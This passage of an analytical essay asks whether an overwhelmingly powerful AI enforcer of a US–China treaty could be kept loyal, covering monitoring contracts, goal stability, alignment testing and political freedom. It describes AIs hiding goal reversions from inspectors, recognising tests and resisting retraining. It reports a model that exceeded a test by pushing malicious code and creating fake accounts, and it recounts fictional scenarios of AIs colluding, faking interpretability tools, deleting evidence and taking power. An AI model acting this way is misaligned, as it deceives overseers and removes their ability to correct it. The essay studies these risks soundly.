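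Rahman's solution is for Ann to secretly take money from the till on some nights. On those nights, she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he reports none. Bob can't be sure of giving the right answer unless he counts.

A second example, with a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson, shows how large the payments have to be. Suppose checking on Friday takes effort that Robinson values at 1. The owner asks Friday to work on nine days out of ten and secretly asks him to slack off on the tenth. Robinson earns 1.11 for correctly reporting that Friday worked and 10 for correctly reporting that he slacked off. If Robinson always checks, he earns 2 a day on average, or 1 after subtracting his effort. If he never checks and gives the same report every day, he also earns 1 on average, whichever report he chooses. Any proportional increase in the payments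 therefore makes checking his best choice. At double the rates, he nets 3 by checking and 2 by guessing.

Staged tests of guardians are common. Airport security agencies try to smuggle weapons past their own inspectors, and police departments have dropped wallets of marked money near officers to see whether they would hand them in. The parties to a treaty could also secretly stage a breach, perhaps a decoy data centre, and check whether the joint enforcer reports it.

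Rahman also answers the regress. Some of the monitor's deviations may be impossible to detect. But if a deviation never changes the pattern of reports, whatever the workers do, the monitor still catches their misconduct as well as proper monitoring would, so nobody has to guard against that deviation. Detectable deviations can cost the monitor money. Rahman therefore does not need an endless series of monitors.

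But the contract requires larger payments as the tests become rarer. If Friday slacked as a test on one day in a hundred, Robinson would need 100 for catching him. The contract also fails if Friday tells Robinson what the owner asked him to do, since both can then avoid the effort. And someone other than the worker has to set the tests, because Friday would have a reason to ignore his own instructions so that he didn't have to pay Robinson. With a joint enforcer, the states that set the tests would also be the states under inspection, so a state caught in a real breach could claim that it was a test.

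A more basic limit is that the contract depends on the owner's power to withhold the monitor's pay. That power is enough for a monitor who might be lazy or dishonest in his reports, but Ann's contract would be useless if Bob could take over the restaurant.

### Bribes and missing evidence

Hurwicz did not analyse his circle formally. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, argues that the circle is vulnerable to collusion, partly because guards indirectly control the people watching them. Suppose guard 1 watches guard 3, who watches guard 2, who watches guard 1. Guard 1 can offer to overlook guard 3's misconduct if guard 3 goes easy on guard 2, who goes easy on guard 1 in return.

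Strulovici then studies a chain in which a new monitor checks each accusation. A monitor who discovers wrongdoing can report it for a reward or hide it for a bribe. The culprit will pay a bribe of up to the fine he would otherwise face, so the reward must be at least that large. But large rewards tempt monitors to invent accusations. To deter this, false accusers must face large fines, and the next monitor then needs a still larger reward to refuse their bribes.

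The rewards have to keep growing along the chain. If the budget capped rewards at ten times the cost of an investigation, and investigations missed half of all wrongdoing, rewards would need to grow by at least 5% at every link and would eventually reach the cap. The monitors can foresee this, so honest investigation breaks down from the first link. Strulovici's answer to who will guard the guardians is "no one" if monitors are purely selfish, neighbours in the chain can make corrupt deals, and rewards are limited.

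That conclusion may not hold for real monitors, who may have consciences or may not trust each other enough to arrange a bribe. But the model shows that adding more monitors does not solve the problem if they all have the same price.

Even without bribes, monitors may be unable to keep each other honest because the evidence runs out. Strulovici's 2020 paper gives the example of an athlete's two blood samples. One laboratory tests the first and another tests the second. Nobody can contradict the second laboratory, so if it is selfish it can report whatever suits it. People then can't learn from its report whether the first laboratory was honest, so the first has no reason to be honest either. The same reasoning applies with 1,000 samples if everyone knows that the supply is limited, but not to a mathematical proof, which people can check as often as they like.

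An enforcer's decisions may leave little evidence to check. Suppose it destroys a secret laboratory and announces that the laboratory was breaking the treaty. If the enforcer holds all the surviving records, the parties may never find out whether it was right. They could require the enforcer to preserve evidence and share it with both sides before acting, though this would be hardest in an emergency.

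Strulovici also finds that honest monitors help only if others believe they are honest. People must trust the second laboratory before its result, even an honest one, can be used to reward or punish the first. An intervenor at the top of a series can therefore keep the guardians below it honest only if people recognise it as an intervenor.

### What keeps a guardian loyal

Elected officials and guards in a circle hold their positions over time, so the prospect of losing those positions can keep them honest. A simple repeated game shows how strong that prospect has to be.

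Suppose a guardian earns 10 in each period and values each period nine tenths as much as the one before. The pay it expects after the current period is worth 9 + 8.1 + 7.29 and so on, which adds up to 90. It also has a chance to betray its office for an extra 60. If it does, the others remove it with probability q, and it loses the 90. On average, betrayal gains 60 and costs 90q, so the guardian stays loyal if

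90q ≥ 60, or q ≥ 2/3.

The threshold is the same if the guardian can abuse its power again in every later period. It also fits a rule Myerson takes from the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler. To deter an official from abusing power, the reward the official would forfeit must be at least the gain from abuse divided by the chance of discovery. Here the gain is 60 and the chance of discovery is two thirds, so the reward must be at least 90.

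In this example, q is the chance that the others discover the betrayal, are able to remove the guardian, and decide to do it. If the chances of these three steps are 95%, 90% and 80%, q is about 68%, which is only just high enough.

A more patient guardian is easier to deter, but only if betrayal brings a one-time gain. A guardian that values each period 99% as much as the one before has 990 to lose, and a 6% chance of removal is enough to deter it. An AI that does not age might be very patient. But seizing power permanently would bring gains in every later period too, and a patient guardian would value those just as highly.

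The parties could also raise the guardian's pay, but this becomes less effective as the guardian grows stronger. The table gives a rough estimate of how quickly, using the earlier formula for the outcome of a fight, with parties of strength 50 and 40 and α = 2. It assumes that the parties always discover a betrayal and act together, and it keeps the gain from betrayal at 60.

| Power of the enforcer | Chance that the parties can remove it | Pay per period needed for loyalty |
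|---|---|---|
| 15 | 97% | 6.9 |
| 60 | 69% | 9.6 |
| 85 | 53% | 12.6 |
| 200 | 17% | 39.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.8% | 830 |

At the original salary of 10, the enforcer stays loyal up to a strength of about 64. At a strength of 1,000, the parties would have to pay it 83 times that salary to keep it loyal. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a stronger enforcer would probably have more than 60 to gain.

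A reward deters betrayal only if the guardian loses it by betraying. As the chance of removal falls toward zero, the salary needed to deter betrayal therefore grows without limit, and at zero no salary is enough. An enforcer that nobody can remove keeps its salary either way, and if the parties stop paying, it can take the money. The parties could still withhold something that force cannot obtain, such as their willing cooperation, but that would restrain the enforcer only if it needed or valued their cooperation.

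Myerson reaches a similar limit in a model of a ruler and a provincial governor. The governor can rule well, take hidden profits, or openly rebel. The ruler can't see the profits but can see crises in the province, which happen more often under a corrupt governor. Suppose corruption brings the governor 2 a year and raises the expected number of crises from 0.1 to 0.5 a year. To deter corruption, each crisis must reduce the governor's future rewards by at least 5, because 0.4 extra crises a year at 5 each cancel out the profit of 2.

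The governor's remaining rewards must also stay worth more than a rebellion. If rebelling is worth 20, the governor must expect at least 25 before a crisis, so that 20 is left after the penalty. The governor therefore has to trust the ruler to honor a debt of 25. If the governor doesn't trust the ruler that far, no scheme of rewards can prevent both corruption and rebellion.

With a joint enforcer, the parties are in the ruler's position. If the enforcer could take everything they own, and wanted it, rebellion would be worth at least as much to it as any reward they could promise. To add a penalty for misconduct, they would then have to promise more than they have.

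### When nobody can remove the guardian

Human rulers have never been quite this strong, because they need other people to carry out their orders. Myerson argues that a ruler's power depends on a reputation for rewarding supporters. If the ruler openly cheats one supporter, the others have reason to stop trusting the ruler's promises, and may misbehave or rebel. This is why rulers throughout history have kept courts or councils where high officials could see how the ruler treated their colleagues. The ruler guards the officials and they collectively guard the ruler, which is a version of Hurwicz's circle.

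Competition also helps in Myerson's account, because a ruling group whose members can't trust each other will soon lose power to a more united one. An overwhelming enforcer would have no competitors strong enough to replace it. If its forces were machines it controlled directly, it would also have no officers who could refuse to serve. A group of AI enforcers might restore some of this mutual dependence, but only if its members could restrain each other.

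The regress of guardians need not be infinite. It can end with voters or with guardians who check one another in a circle, and governments have used both. But each requires someone who can still punish the guardian. Voters must be able to remove officials who want to stay, and guardians in a circle must be able to punish one another. No one could punish an enforcer that can defeat everyone. Rahman's tests could still reveal that it was misbehaving, but the parties could do nothing about it.

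In the repeated game, voters and circles work by keeping q high. The remaining option, an intervenor, does not want what betrayal would bring, so it has nothing to gain by betraying and stays loyal even with no chance of removal. This holds only if the gain is zero or less. A guardian that could gain 1 by betrayal would need only about a 1% chance of removal to stay loyal, but with no chance of removal it would betray for 1 as readily as for 60.

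Hurwicz's intervenors need both the means and the desire to uphold the rules. An overwhelming enforcer has the means by design, so the claim that it would be safe is a claim about its motives, like Glaucon's claim about the guardians of Plato's city. The theory of institutions cannot establish whether people could build an AI that wants to uphold the rules, and know that they had succeeded.

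## Stable goals, checked once when the enforcer is built

Even if nobody can control the goals of an enforcer once it is overwhelmingly powerful, supporters of building one can answer that nobody will need to, as long as the parties get those goals right at the start and the goals don't change. The parties would build one of Hurwicz's intervenors instead of hoping to find one. They would train the system together, confirm that it wants to keep the terms before arming it, and then rely on that goal to last.

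### Two AIs that build a third

Dai (2008) sketches the purest form of this answer in *trade or merge?*, a message to an online mailing list. The message starts with two companies that want to cooperate. They can trade, but then they have to pay for bargaining and for enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each company knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of those costs but brings others, because the new company's managers have interests of their own and the owners have to keep watching them.

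Dai suggested that two AIs could merge without having to keep watching anyone. They would build a third AI and hand it all their information and physical assets. If U_A measures how much the first AI values an outcome and U_B how much the second does, the third AI would maximize

w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B,

where the weight w, between 0 and 1, is whatever the two have agreed on. They would need to verify only once, during construction, that the new AI will really pursue this. Dai thought this was much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. One likely reason is that both sides can watch each step of a joint construction, whereas an existing AI could display one program and run another.

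Handing over the assets is risky, though. If A goes first, B could keep everything it has and face a disarmed rival. The builders can deal with this by giving the new AI a rule to follow until the merger is complete. If only one of A and B has handed over its assets, the new AI acts exactly as that one would have.

Suppose the merger is worth 5 to each side and continued rivalry is worth 3. If A transfers its assets to the new AI and B doesn't, the AI uses them just as A would have, so the rivalry continues and each side gets 3. If both transfer, each gets 5. A side that transfers therefore never does worse than if it had held back, and it does better if the other side transfers too.

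The rule works only if the new AI can tell when a transfer is complete. B might hand over 35 of its 40 units of power and hide the rest. Even a perfect inspection of the new AI would not reveal the other 5 units, because B still holds them.

Dai also considered minds that cannot merge in this way but can rewrite themselves. They could all adopt the same combined goal if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, can verify and enforce the change. Dai thought this process might stop when only two groups remain, and asked, "who will act as the trusted third party?"

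The United States and China would face the same question. Neither will dissolve itself and let a machine take its place, and no neutral country has both the expertise and the power to certify an enforcer for them. The enforcer is meant to become their trusted third party, but they can't rely on its own assurances while deciding whether to arm it, so each country would have to check it with its own experts and tools.

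### Why an agent would keep its goals

Checking the enforcer's goals once is enough only if those goals last. The researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that sufficiently intelligent agents would tend to pursue certain subgoals, such as survival and self-improvement, almost whatever they ultimately wanted. Keeping their present goals, known as goal stability, is another such subgoal. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, explain why with the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips. If it considers switching to thumbtacks, it judges the switch by the number of paperclips that would result, because that is its only standard. Switching would lead to fewer paperclips, so it keeps its goal.

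An enforcer that wants both parties to keep the treaty would reason the same way about a change that made it favour A. It would refuse the change because it would foresee A getting away with breaches. It would have the same reason to stop A's engineers from making the change, and to build successors that share its goal. This partly supports Forethought's hope for tamper-proof motivations.

But the argument shows only that such an agent would try to keep its goals. Neyman's night watchman would have to keep improving itself, and at each step it would face the same problem its human builders did, which is how to give a new and more capable system the right goals. The argument also applies most clearly to an agent with one definite goal. It is much less clear what happens with a collection of learned tendencies, some of which conflict in unusual situations.

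A goal can also lose its meaning as an agent learns more, which researchers call an ontological crisis. Miller and colleagues mention an AI that wants to maximize the number of souls that go to heaven and then works out that heaven doesn't exist. A treaty signed today would refer to states, armies and territory. If power came to depend on something else, an enforcer faithful to the treaty would still have to decide what those terms now covered, and nobody could check that decision in advance.

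Where the argument holds, the enforcer would protect a mistaken goal as firmly as the intended one. Suppose the parties want an enforcer that prevents breaches, but they train it only on examples of breaches that inspectors had confirmed, and it ends up with the goal of preventing confirmed breaches. It could achieve that goal by stopping inspectors from confirming breaches. When the parties notice and try to retrain it, it judges the retraining by its current goal, predicts that retraining would lead to more confirmed breaches, and resists.

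An enforcer whose goals drifted easily would also be dangerous, because a good one could turn bad, but the parties would have some chance of correcting a bad one. With a stable enforcer, the parties may get no second chance, so they depend much more on the first check.

### When bargaining could change them

Omohundro allowed for exceptions. For example, an agent that wants others to believe its threats might give itself a real desire for revenge and reveal this to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. Miller and colleagues extend this into a general argument that an AI may change its goals to change how others treat it. They say the AI must expect the change to serve its old goals better, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to observe its goals, at least in part.

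The first condition can be met because others may respond to the AI's goals themselves, not just to its behavior. If they responded only to behavior, the AI could adopt whatever behavior worked best by its old goals without changing those goals. Suppose Alice doesn't believe an AI's promise to reward her for treating it well, because once she has done so, it will gain nothing by rewarding her. The AI can solve this commitment problem by visibly changing its goals so that it hates to break promises, which no human ruler has ever been able to do. Alice can then trust it, and both of them gain.

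How much an AI needs others depends on its power. Miller and colleagues think that an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would probably keep its goals. An enforcer that could defeat all the parties together would be in this position, but one that they could overrule would not. Suppose A and B are about to dismantle an enforcer they can overrule, and A offers not to take part if the enforcer gives extra weight to A's interests and lets A inspect the change. The enforcer may serve its original goal best by accepting and becoming slightly biased, because it couldn't uphold the treaty at all if it were dismantled.

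This makes it hard for the parties to have both kinds of protection. An enforcer weak enough for them to overrule has reasons to bargain over its goals, while one too strong to overrule will tend to keep whatever goals it has, including wrong ones.

The parties might try to build an enforcer that refuses to give in to any such pressure. Miller and colleagues suggest that an AI could protect itself from blackmail by publicly changing itself to strongly dislike giving in, so that blackmailers would expect to gain nothing. But they find blackmail hard to define, since a barista also withholds coffee until the customer pays. If the parties told a misbehaving enforcer to correct itself or lose its funding, it might treat that as blackmail too.

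Several small changes can also leave an agent with goals it would never have chosen. In another of the paper's examples, one AI wants paperclips and another wants thumbtacks. To trust each other, both change their goals to value the two equally. They then meet a powerful third AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree, because by their new goals the extra thumbtacks are worth more than all the paperclips they give up. The first AI accepted both changes voluntarily, and it now opposes paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

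It could have avoided this by accepting the first change only if it also adopted a rule against any later change that would be a loss by the standard of its original goals. The parties could give an enforcer a similar rule, with the treaty as the fixed standard, but the rule would also protect any errors in the treaty.

An AI might do better still by changing its goals only temporarily. Miller and colleagues describe one that adopts new goals, but first hides a program near its code that will later switch it back. The new goals would be genuine on the day of the inspection, so even an inspector who could read them perfectly would miss the danger. The AI would then have its own reason to search for the program, because it would no longer want to go back, but it might not find it.

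The paper is theoretical. It reports no experiments, and it assumes agents have tidy goals that they can rewrite at will. It does show that whether an agent tends to keep its goals depends on its circumstances, so the parties can't assume that every design will keep them.

### Four separate requirements

The reply works only if four things are true:

1. The terms are right. The treaty asks for what the parties would want, even in cases they did not foresee.
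2. The goals match the terms.
3. Both parties can prove the match before they arm the enforcer.
4. The match persists for as long as the enforcer has its power.

Each can fail while the others hold. Suppose a treaty limits military AI by capping the number of chips each side may own. If someone invents a far better chip, an enforcer that counts chips faithfully will protect nobody, because the terms were wrong. If the enforcer has learned to keep the reported count low instead of the real one, its goals don't match the terms, even if the terms are sound. If its goals do match but B can't confirm it, B may refuse to sign, or may attack a good enforcer. Even if everything is right on the first day, a successor built 40 years later might decide that the cap is out of date.

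Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) briefly argue for optimism about the second requirement in *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional account of the next few years. They argue that anyone who can align a superintelligence to a company's written specification can also align it to a treaty. They call this impossible today but expect it to be easy once somebody has solved alignment for superintelligent systems.

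This seems right, but a treaty makes the third requirement much harder to meet. A company only has to convince itself that its model is safe, while each party to a treaty has to be convinced that an enforcer its main rival helped to build is safe. Each also has reason to suspect the other's evidence.

### What a passed test is worth

The parties will probably use tests to check whether the enforcer is aligned, and tests sometimes fail aligned systems and pass misaligned ones. Suppose the parties think there is a 20% chance that their enforcer is misaligned, and their tests pass 98% of aligned systems and 25% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 such systems, 784 of the 800 aligned ones would pass, as would 50 of the 200 misaligned ones. So 50 of the 834 systems that pass would be misaligned, which means an enforcer that passes still has about a 6% chance of being misaligned.

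The result depends mostly on how often misaligned systems pass. If 90% of them do, perhaps because they can tell when someone is testing them, 180 of the 964 that pass are misaligned. The parties have then reduced their risk only from 20% to 19%.

It also depends on what each party believed beforehand. China might put the starting risk at 50% if it suspected that American engineers had tampered with the system.

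| Risk of misalignment before the test | Misaligned systems that pass | Risk after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 6% |
| 20% | 90% | 19% |
| 50% | 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 90% | 48% |

After both parties watch the enforcer pass the better test, the trusting party puts the risk at 6% and the suspicious party puts it at 20%. A test that satisfies one party may therefore leave the other unwilling to sign.

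More tests help only if they miss misaligned systems for different reasons. If misaligned systems pass by luck, only 12 or 13 of the 50 that passed the first test would pass a second, and the risk would fall from 6% to under 2%. If those 50 passed because they recognise tests, they would pass the second as well, and the risk would stay at about 6%. The parties could even make their own test less reliable if they respond to each failure by adjusting the system until it passes, since this may only train it to pass.

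### A small risk every year

The fourth requirement has different arithmetic, because the risk accumulates. Suppose an enforcer that starts out aligned has a 0.1% chance each year of losing its goals, through a faulty self-improvement, say, or a bargain with one of the parties. The chance that this has happened within n years is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 10% over a century and 63% over a millennium. To keep the risk over a millennium down to 1%, the yearly chance would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times smaller.

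Most of the yearly risk may come from building successors, in which case the number of successors matters more than the number of years. An enforcer that replaced itself every month would build 1,200 successors in a century. For the total risk over that century to stay at 1%, each successor could have only about a 1 in 120,000 chance of having the wrong goals.

Assuming a constant risk may be too pessimistic, since a more capable enforcer might become better at preserving its goals. A change in those goals would also cause only occasional trouble, rather than a permanent loss, if the parties could notice and reverse it. But outsiders can't repair an enforcer that nobody can overrule, and this reply depends on its not needing repair. Combining the better test's 6% with the 10% for a century gives about a 15% chance that the parties are living under a misaligned enforcer by the end of that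 century.

### What anyone could check in 2026

These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But several investigations published in October 2026 show how far developers and outside experts could check the goals of the most capable models of the time.

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had missed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed part of the report. Anthropic based its argument on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training processes, an analysis of the current models' training, and its alignment tests. Each of these alone supported only a weaker verdict, such as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several weak reasons can add up to a strong one if they fail independently, but a model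 that hid its goals well might defeat more than one of them at once. Anthropic acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

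A joint enforcer could not rely on the same main reason, because it has to be very capable to do its job. The parties would need the part of the case that METR found inadequate. They would also want much better access than METR had. METR did a fairly lightweight review of Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. A government could hardly accept those terms when deciding whether to arm a machine that its rival helped build.

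Some of the difficulty of testing became visible in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, was testing whether Claude Mythos 5 could hack into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The testers had left internet access on, and the model's usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations. AISI (2026) reported that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

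Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that an attack would harm real people. AISI found that telling the model its target was real and unrelated to the test did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues saw similar results in models from other companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

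Asking an enforcer what it would do, and whether that would be right, would give only weak evidence about its conduct, because Mythos 5 could often give the right judgement and then act against it. Good conduct in a test is better evidence, but still ambiguous. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replayed scenario, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

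This is close to the difference between the 6% and 19% risks in the earlier example. If training improved the models, a pass is some evidence of alignment, but if they only recognised the test, misaligned systems will pass nearly as often as aligned ones. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. That is sensible, but it leaves open how much good behaviour should reassure the parties.

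The incident is weak evidence of how often a system trained to keep a treaty would misbehave, because the model was working on a hacking task without its normal safeguards. Two expert teams had difficulty agreeing on why later models behaved better, even though they could run repeated experiments on the model, and that difficulty would also apply to a joint enforcer.

A mathematical proof would avoid the uncertainty of testing, and AI has made proofs about software much easier to produce. Anthropic (2026) announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. One result is that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Work like this used to take experts years; verifying a single operating system kernel,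 seL4, took 20 person-years.

But these proofs are about code that people can read line by line and properties that they can state exactly. A large AI model's behaviour comes from a vast number of numerical parameters that were learned in training, not written to a specification, and nobody has an exact mathematical definition of wanting to keep a treaty. Dai's AIs could verify their creation because they had agreed on a definite goal and could recognise it in the construction. The builders of a present-day model can't verify its goals this way.

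Proofs could still show that the software controlling the weapons accepts commands only from the model that both sides inspected, or that neither party can replace that model without the other's key. This would help with persistence by making outside tampering harder, but it would not establish what the model's goals are.

### Consensus-1 in two scenarios

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, has published two scenarios in which rivals build a joint enforcer called Consensus-1. Both are fiction and are not evidence that events would go this way. They are useful because they describe the construction step by step and specify who does the checking.

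In the darker of *AI 2027*'s two endings, an American company has built a superintelligence, Agent-5, with goals its makers never intended, and China's leading AI is misaligned too. Agent-5 helped design the system that monitors it. It also made a fake tool for reading the insides of AI models, which gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. In 2028 the two AIs secretly agree to support each other against the humans.

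By 2029 America and China have enormous new arsenals, and they agree to stop the arms race. Their AIs propose a joint successor, Consensus-1, that would replace them both and want both countries to flourish. The AIs design it and its hardware together, and both countries swap their old chips for new ones under international monitoring. But Consensus-1 is a compromise between the goals of the two misaligned AIs, and nothing is left that could oppose it. It waits to make success more certain, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

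The two AIs' arrangement is Dai's merger, and it works. They agreed on terms, built a system whose goal was to keep them, and could check that it had that goal. The two governments succeeded only in monitoring the chips. They had left the rest of the verification to AIs whose own goals they had never managed to verify. Checking an enforcer once is enough only if the checkers have already been verified, so the regress of guardians came back during construction.

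In the other ending, the American AI, Safer-4, is aligned with its masters and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is not. The Americans tell China this and offer to prove it if they can examine DeepCent-2, but Chinese leaders suspect a trick. China uses its own data centres to run a series of tests that Safer-4 designed, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans then ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security there. The talks make no progress, even though the Americans are right about DeepCent-2.

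The two AIs then design Consensus-1, whose first priority, above any later orders or retraining, is to enforce their treaty. Kokotajlo and colleagues use a different rule for transferring power than Dai's merger does, with both countries replacing their chips gradually and in step. If one side defected when 30% of its chips were new, it would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its rival's. China's leaders accept the public treaty without knowing that DeepCent-2 has betrayed them in a secret one, and they lose power in 2030. Verification could also fail even if the AIs don't scheme, because a few insiders at one builder could make a model secretly loyal to them and have it pass that loyalty on to its successors.

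AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario with a closer race among several American companies. By December 2027, three AIs matter. Elara-3 serves the United States more or less as intended. Deep-2 is misaligned and has great influence in China. Agent-4 is also misaligned. It has escaped from its makers, and more than a dozen countries now run it. Earlier, the American government had ordered Elara-3 and Agent-4 to test each other's alignment. Agent-4 deleted the most damaging evidence from its own records and cast suspicion on Elara-3, so the human scientists could not be sure what the results meant.

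With the world close to war, the three AIs negotiate. Deep-2 will get half of outer space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 a quarter on behalf of America and its allies. The AIs design Consensus-1 to enforce both a public treaty on AI arms control and this division of space, which only the top of the American government knows about. It takes nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. In the meantime, the countries shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power, cut the fast connections between the remaining chips, and hope that less than 5% of the total is hidden.

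In the scenario, Consensus-1 serves as an impartial arbiter and no war breaks out between the AIs, although humanity loses three quarters of space and the Chinese government loses power. Its makers are far more capable than any human engineer, yet they think it only very likely that they gave it the right goals, and are "not entirely confident". The scenario's author tried other endings, ran into problems with them, and returned to Consensus-1, unsure whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

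The author explains that the three AIs are right to trust Consensus-1 because they designed it. Many world leaders also trust it, and some later find that it was enforcing a much broader deal than the one they signed. They could not have understood its design well enough to discover this, and they had few alternatives to the treaty except war.

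## Whether a power that is never misused is still unchecked

Suppose the treaty is sound, the enforcer has the goal of upholding it, both sides know this, and the enforcer's goals will never change. The enforcer is also far stronger than the parties combined, which makes it an unchecked power. But it will never misuse that power, which raises the question of what the parties could still object to.

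Philosophers disagree about this because they disagree about what makes someone free.

### The doorkeeper and the kindly master

Isaiah Berlin, who gave the best-known modern account of freedom as non-interference, compared a person's options to doors. People are free to the extent that nobody closes their doors. Doors they don't want to use also count, since otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to enjoy prison.

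In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, the philosopher Philip Pettit (2024) imagines a doorkeeper who leaves every door open but could shut any of them at will. People can go where they like only as long as he lets them, so Pettit concludes that they are not free. On this view, which Pettit traces to the Roman republic, freedom is non-domination, meaning that nobody else has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will, whether or not they use it. Interfering can mean removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the person about it.

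The classic example is a slave whose kindly master lets him do as he pleases all his life. If freedom means not being interfered with, this slave is free. The Romans still considered him unfree, because he did as he pleased only with his master's permission. Pettit sees the same relationship today between workers and an employer whom the law lets fire them at will, however kind the employer is.

On Berlin's view, a faithful enforcer takes away only the options the treaty forbids, such as training AI above an agreed limit. On Pettit's view, the enforcer is a kindly master, because the parties can do what the treaty allows only as long as the enforcer lets them.

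A supporter might reply that the parties asked for this. Pettit does allow people to arrange for others to interfere with them. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) describes a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes him promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If the man asks for the key tonight and the friend refuses, the friend is interfering, but on the man's own terms.

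This works only if the man controls the arrangement. If the friend keeps to the 24 hours purely out of goodwill, he still dominates the man. Likewise, if the major powers agreed to retire Neyman's night watchman and it refused, they could not force it to. The terms they wrote would remain in force because the enforcer chose to keep them.

### Risk and subjection

*Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) separates two reasons to worry about a powerful agent. One is the probability that it will interfere. The other is that it has the power to interfere at all, which remains a reason to worry however low that probability is.

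People who raise the relocation objection may fear that the enforcer will misuse its power, or they may object to the parties being subject to it even if it always behaves perfectly. Evidence about the enforcer's goals can lower the risk of misuse, but the parties would still be subject to its power.

One enforcer can be safer than another even though its power is less checked. The parties together have a 97% chance of defeating the earlier enforcer of 15. If it has a 20% chance of being misaligned, the chance of misuse that they can't correct is about 0.6%. If excellent evidence reduces a second enforcer's chance of misalignment to 0.1%, the second is safer, even if the parties have no way to defeat it.

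Some republicans link subjection more closely to risk. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, describes the unfree as people subjected to a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that warranted beliefs about probability can sometimes help settle who is unfree. On a theory like this, good evidence that an enforcer is unlikely to interfere arbitrarily might make the parties somewhat freer as well as safer.

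Some critics go further and say that only risk matters. Simpson reports that they think a theory of non-interference can capture everything valuable in Pettit's view if it also counts likely future interference. If so, the objection would not apply to an enforcer whose goals are certain to be right and permanent.

Pettit replies to such critics that people under someone's power have reason to flatter him, and that nobody becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". He suggests an "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. The argument about flattery is persuasive for ordinary masters, whose moods can change. It is weaker for an enforcer that both parties know to be faithful, because they would gain nothing by flattering it. But in practice they would never be quite certain, and a state that was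 99% sure would still have some reason to flatter the enforcer.

### Sparrow on friendly AI

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Much research since then has tried to ensure that a superintelligent AI would care about people. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies Pettit's theory and concludes that if this research succeeded, people would be the pets of a kind owner.

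Sparrow considers several ways to avoid this problem. A friendly AI might interfere only when this is in people's interests, but a benevolent dictator who does the same is still a dictator. The AI might instead ask people what they want and carry out their decisions. Sparrow thinks this is better but not enough, because power is compatible with freedom only if people can also resist it when they find the reasons for its use unconvincing. Citizens can overthrow a government as a last resort, but they probably couldn't overthrow a superintelligence.

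The last possible way to avoid unchecked power is to build an AI enforcer that is guaranteed never to want to harm anyone. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions "to their limits", but still thinks people would be unfree, because the AI could harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, presumably because its design made it impossible for it ever to want to.

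Much therefore depends on whether the AI is unable to do harm or will simply never want to. According to Simpson, Pettit accepts an internal restraint if it disables a person as a phobia does, but not if it is only a moral conviction. Goal stability of the kind Omohundro described seems closer to conviction, because the enforcer could rewrite its goals and chooses not to. To satisfy Pettit, the builders would have to make certain acts impossible for the enforcer, not just make its goals permanent.

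Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such limits on a superintelligence, or that a system with them would really be an agent. The second doubt is weak because, as Luck (2024) points out in *Freedom, AI and God*, most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. But Sparrow also warns that wrong motives are more dangerous if they are fixed in place, so hardwiring could reduce subjection while increasing risk.

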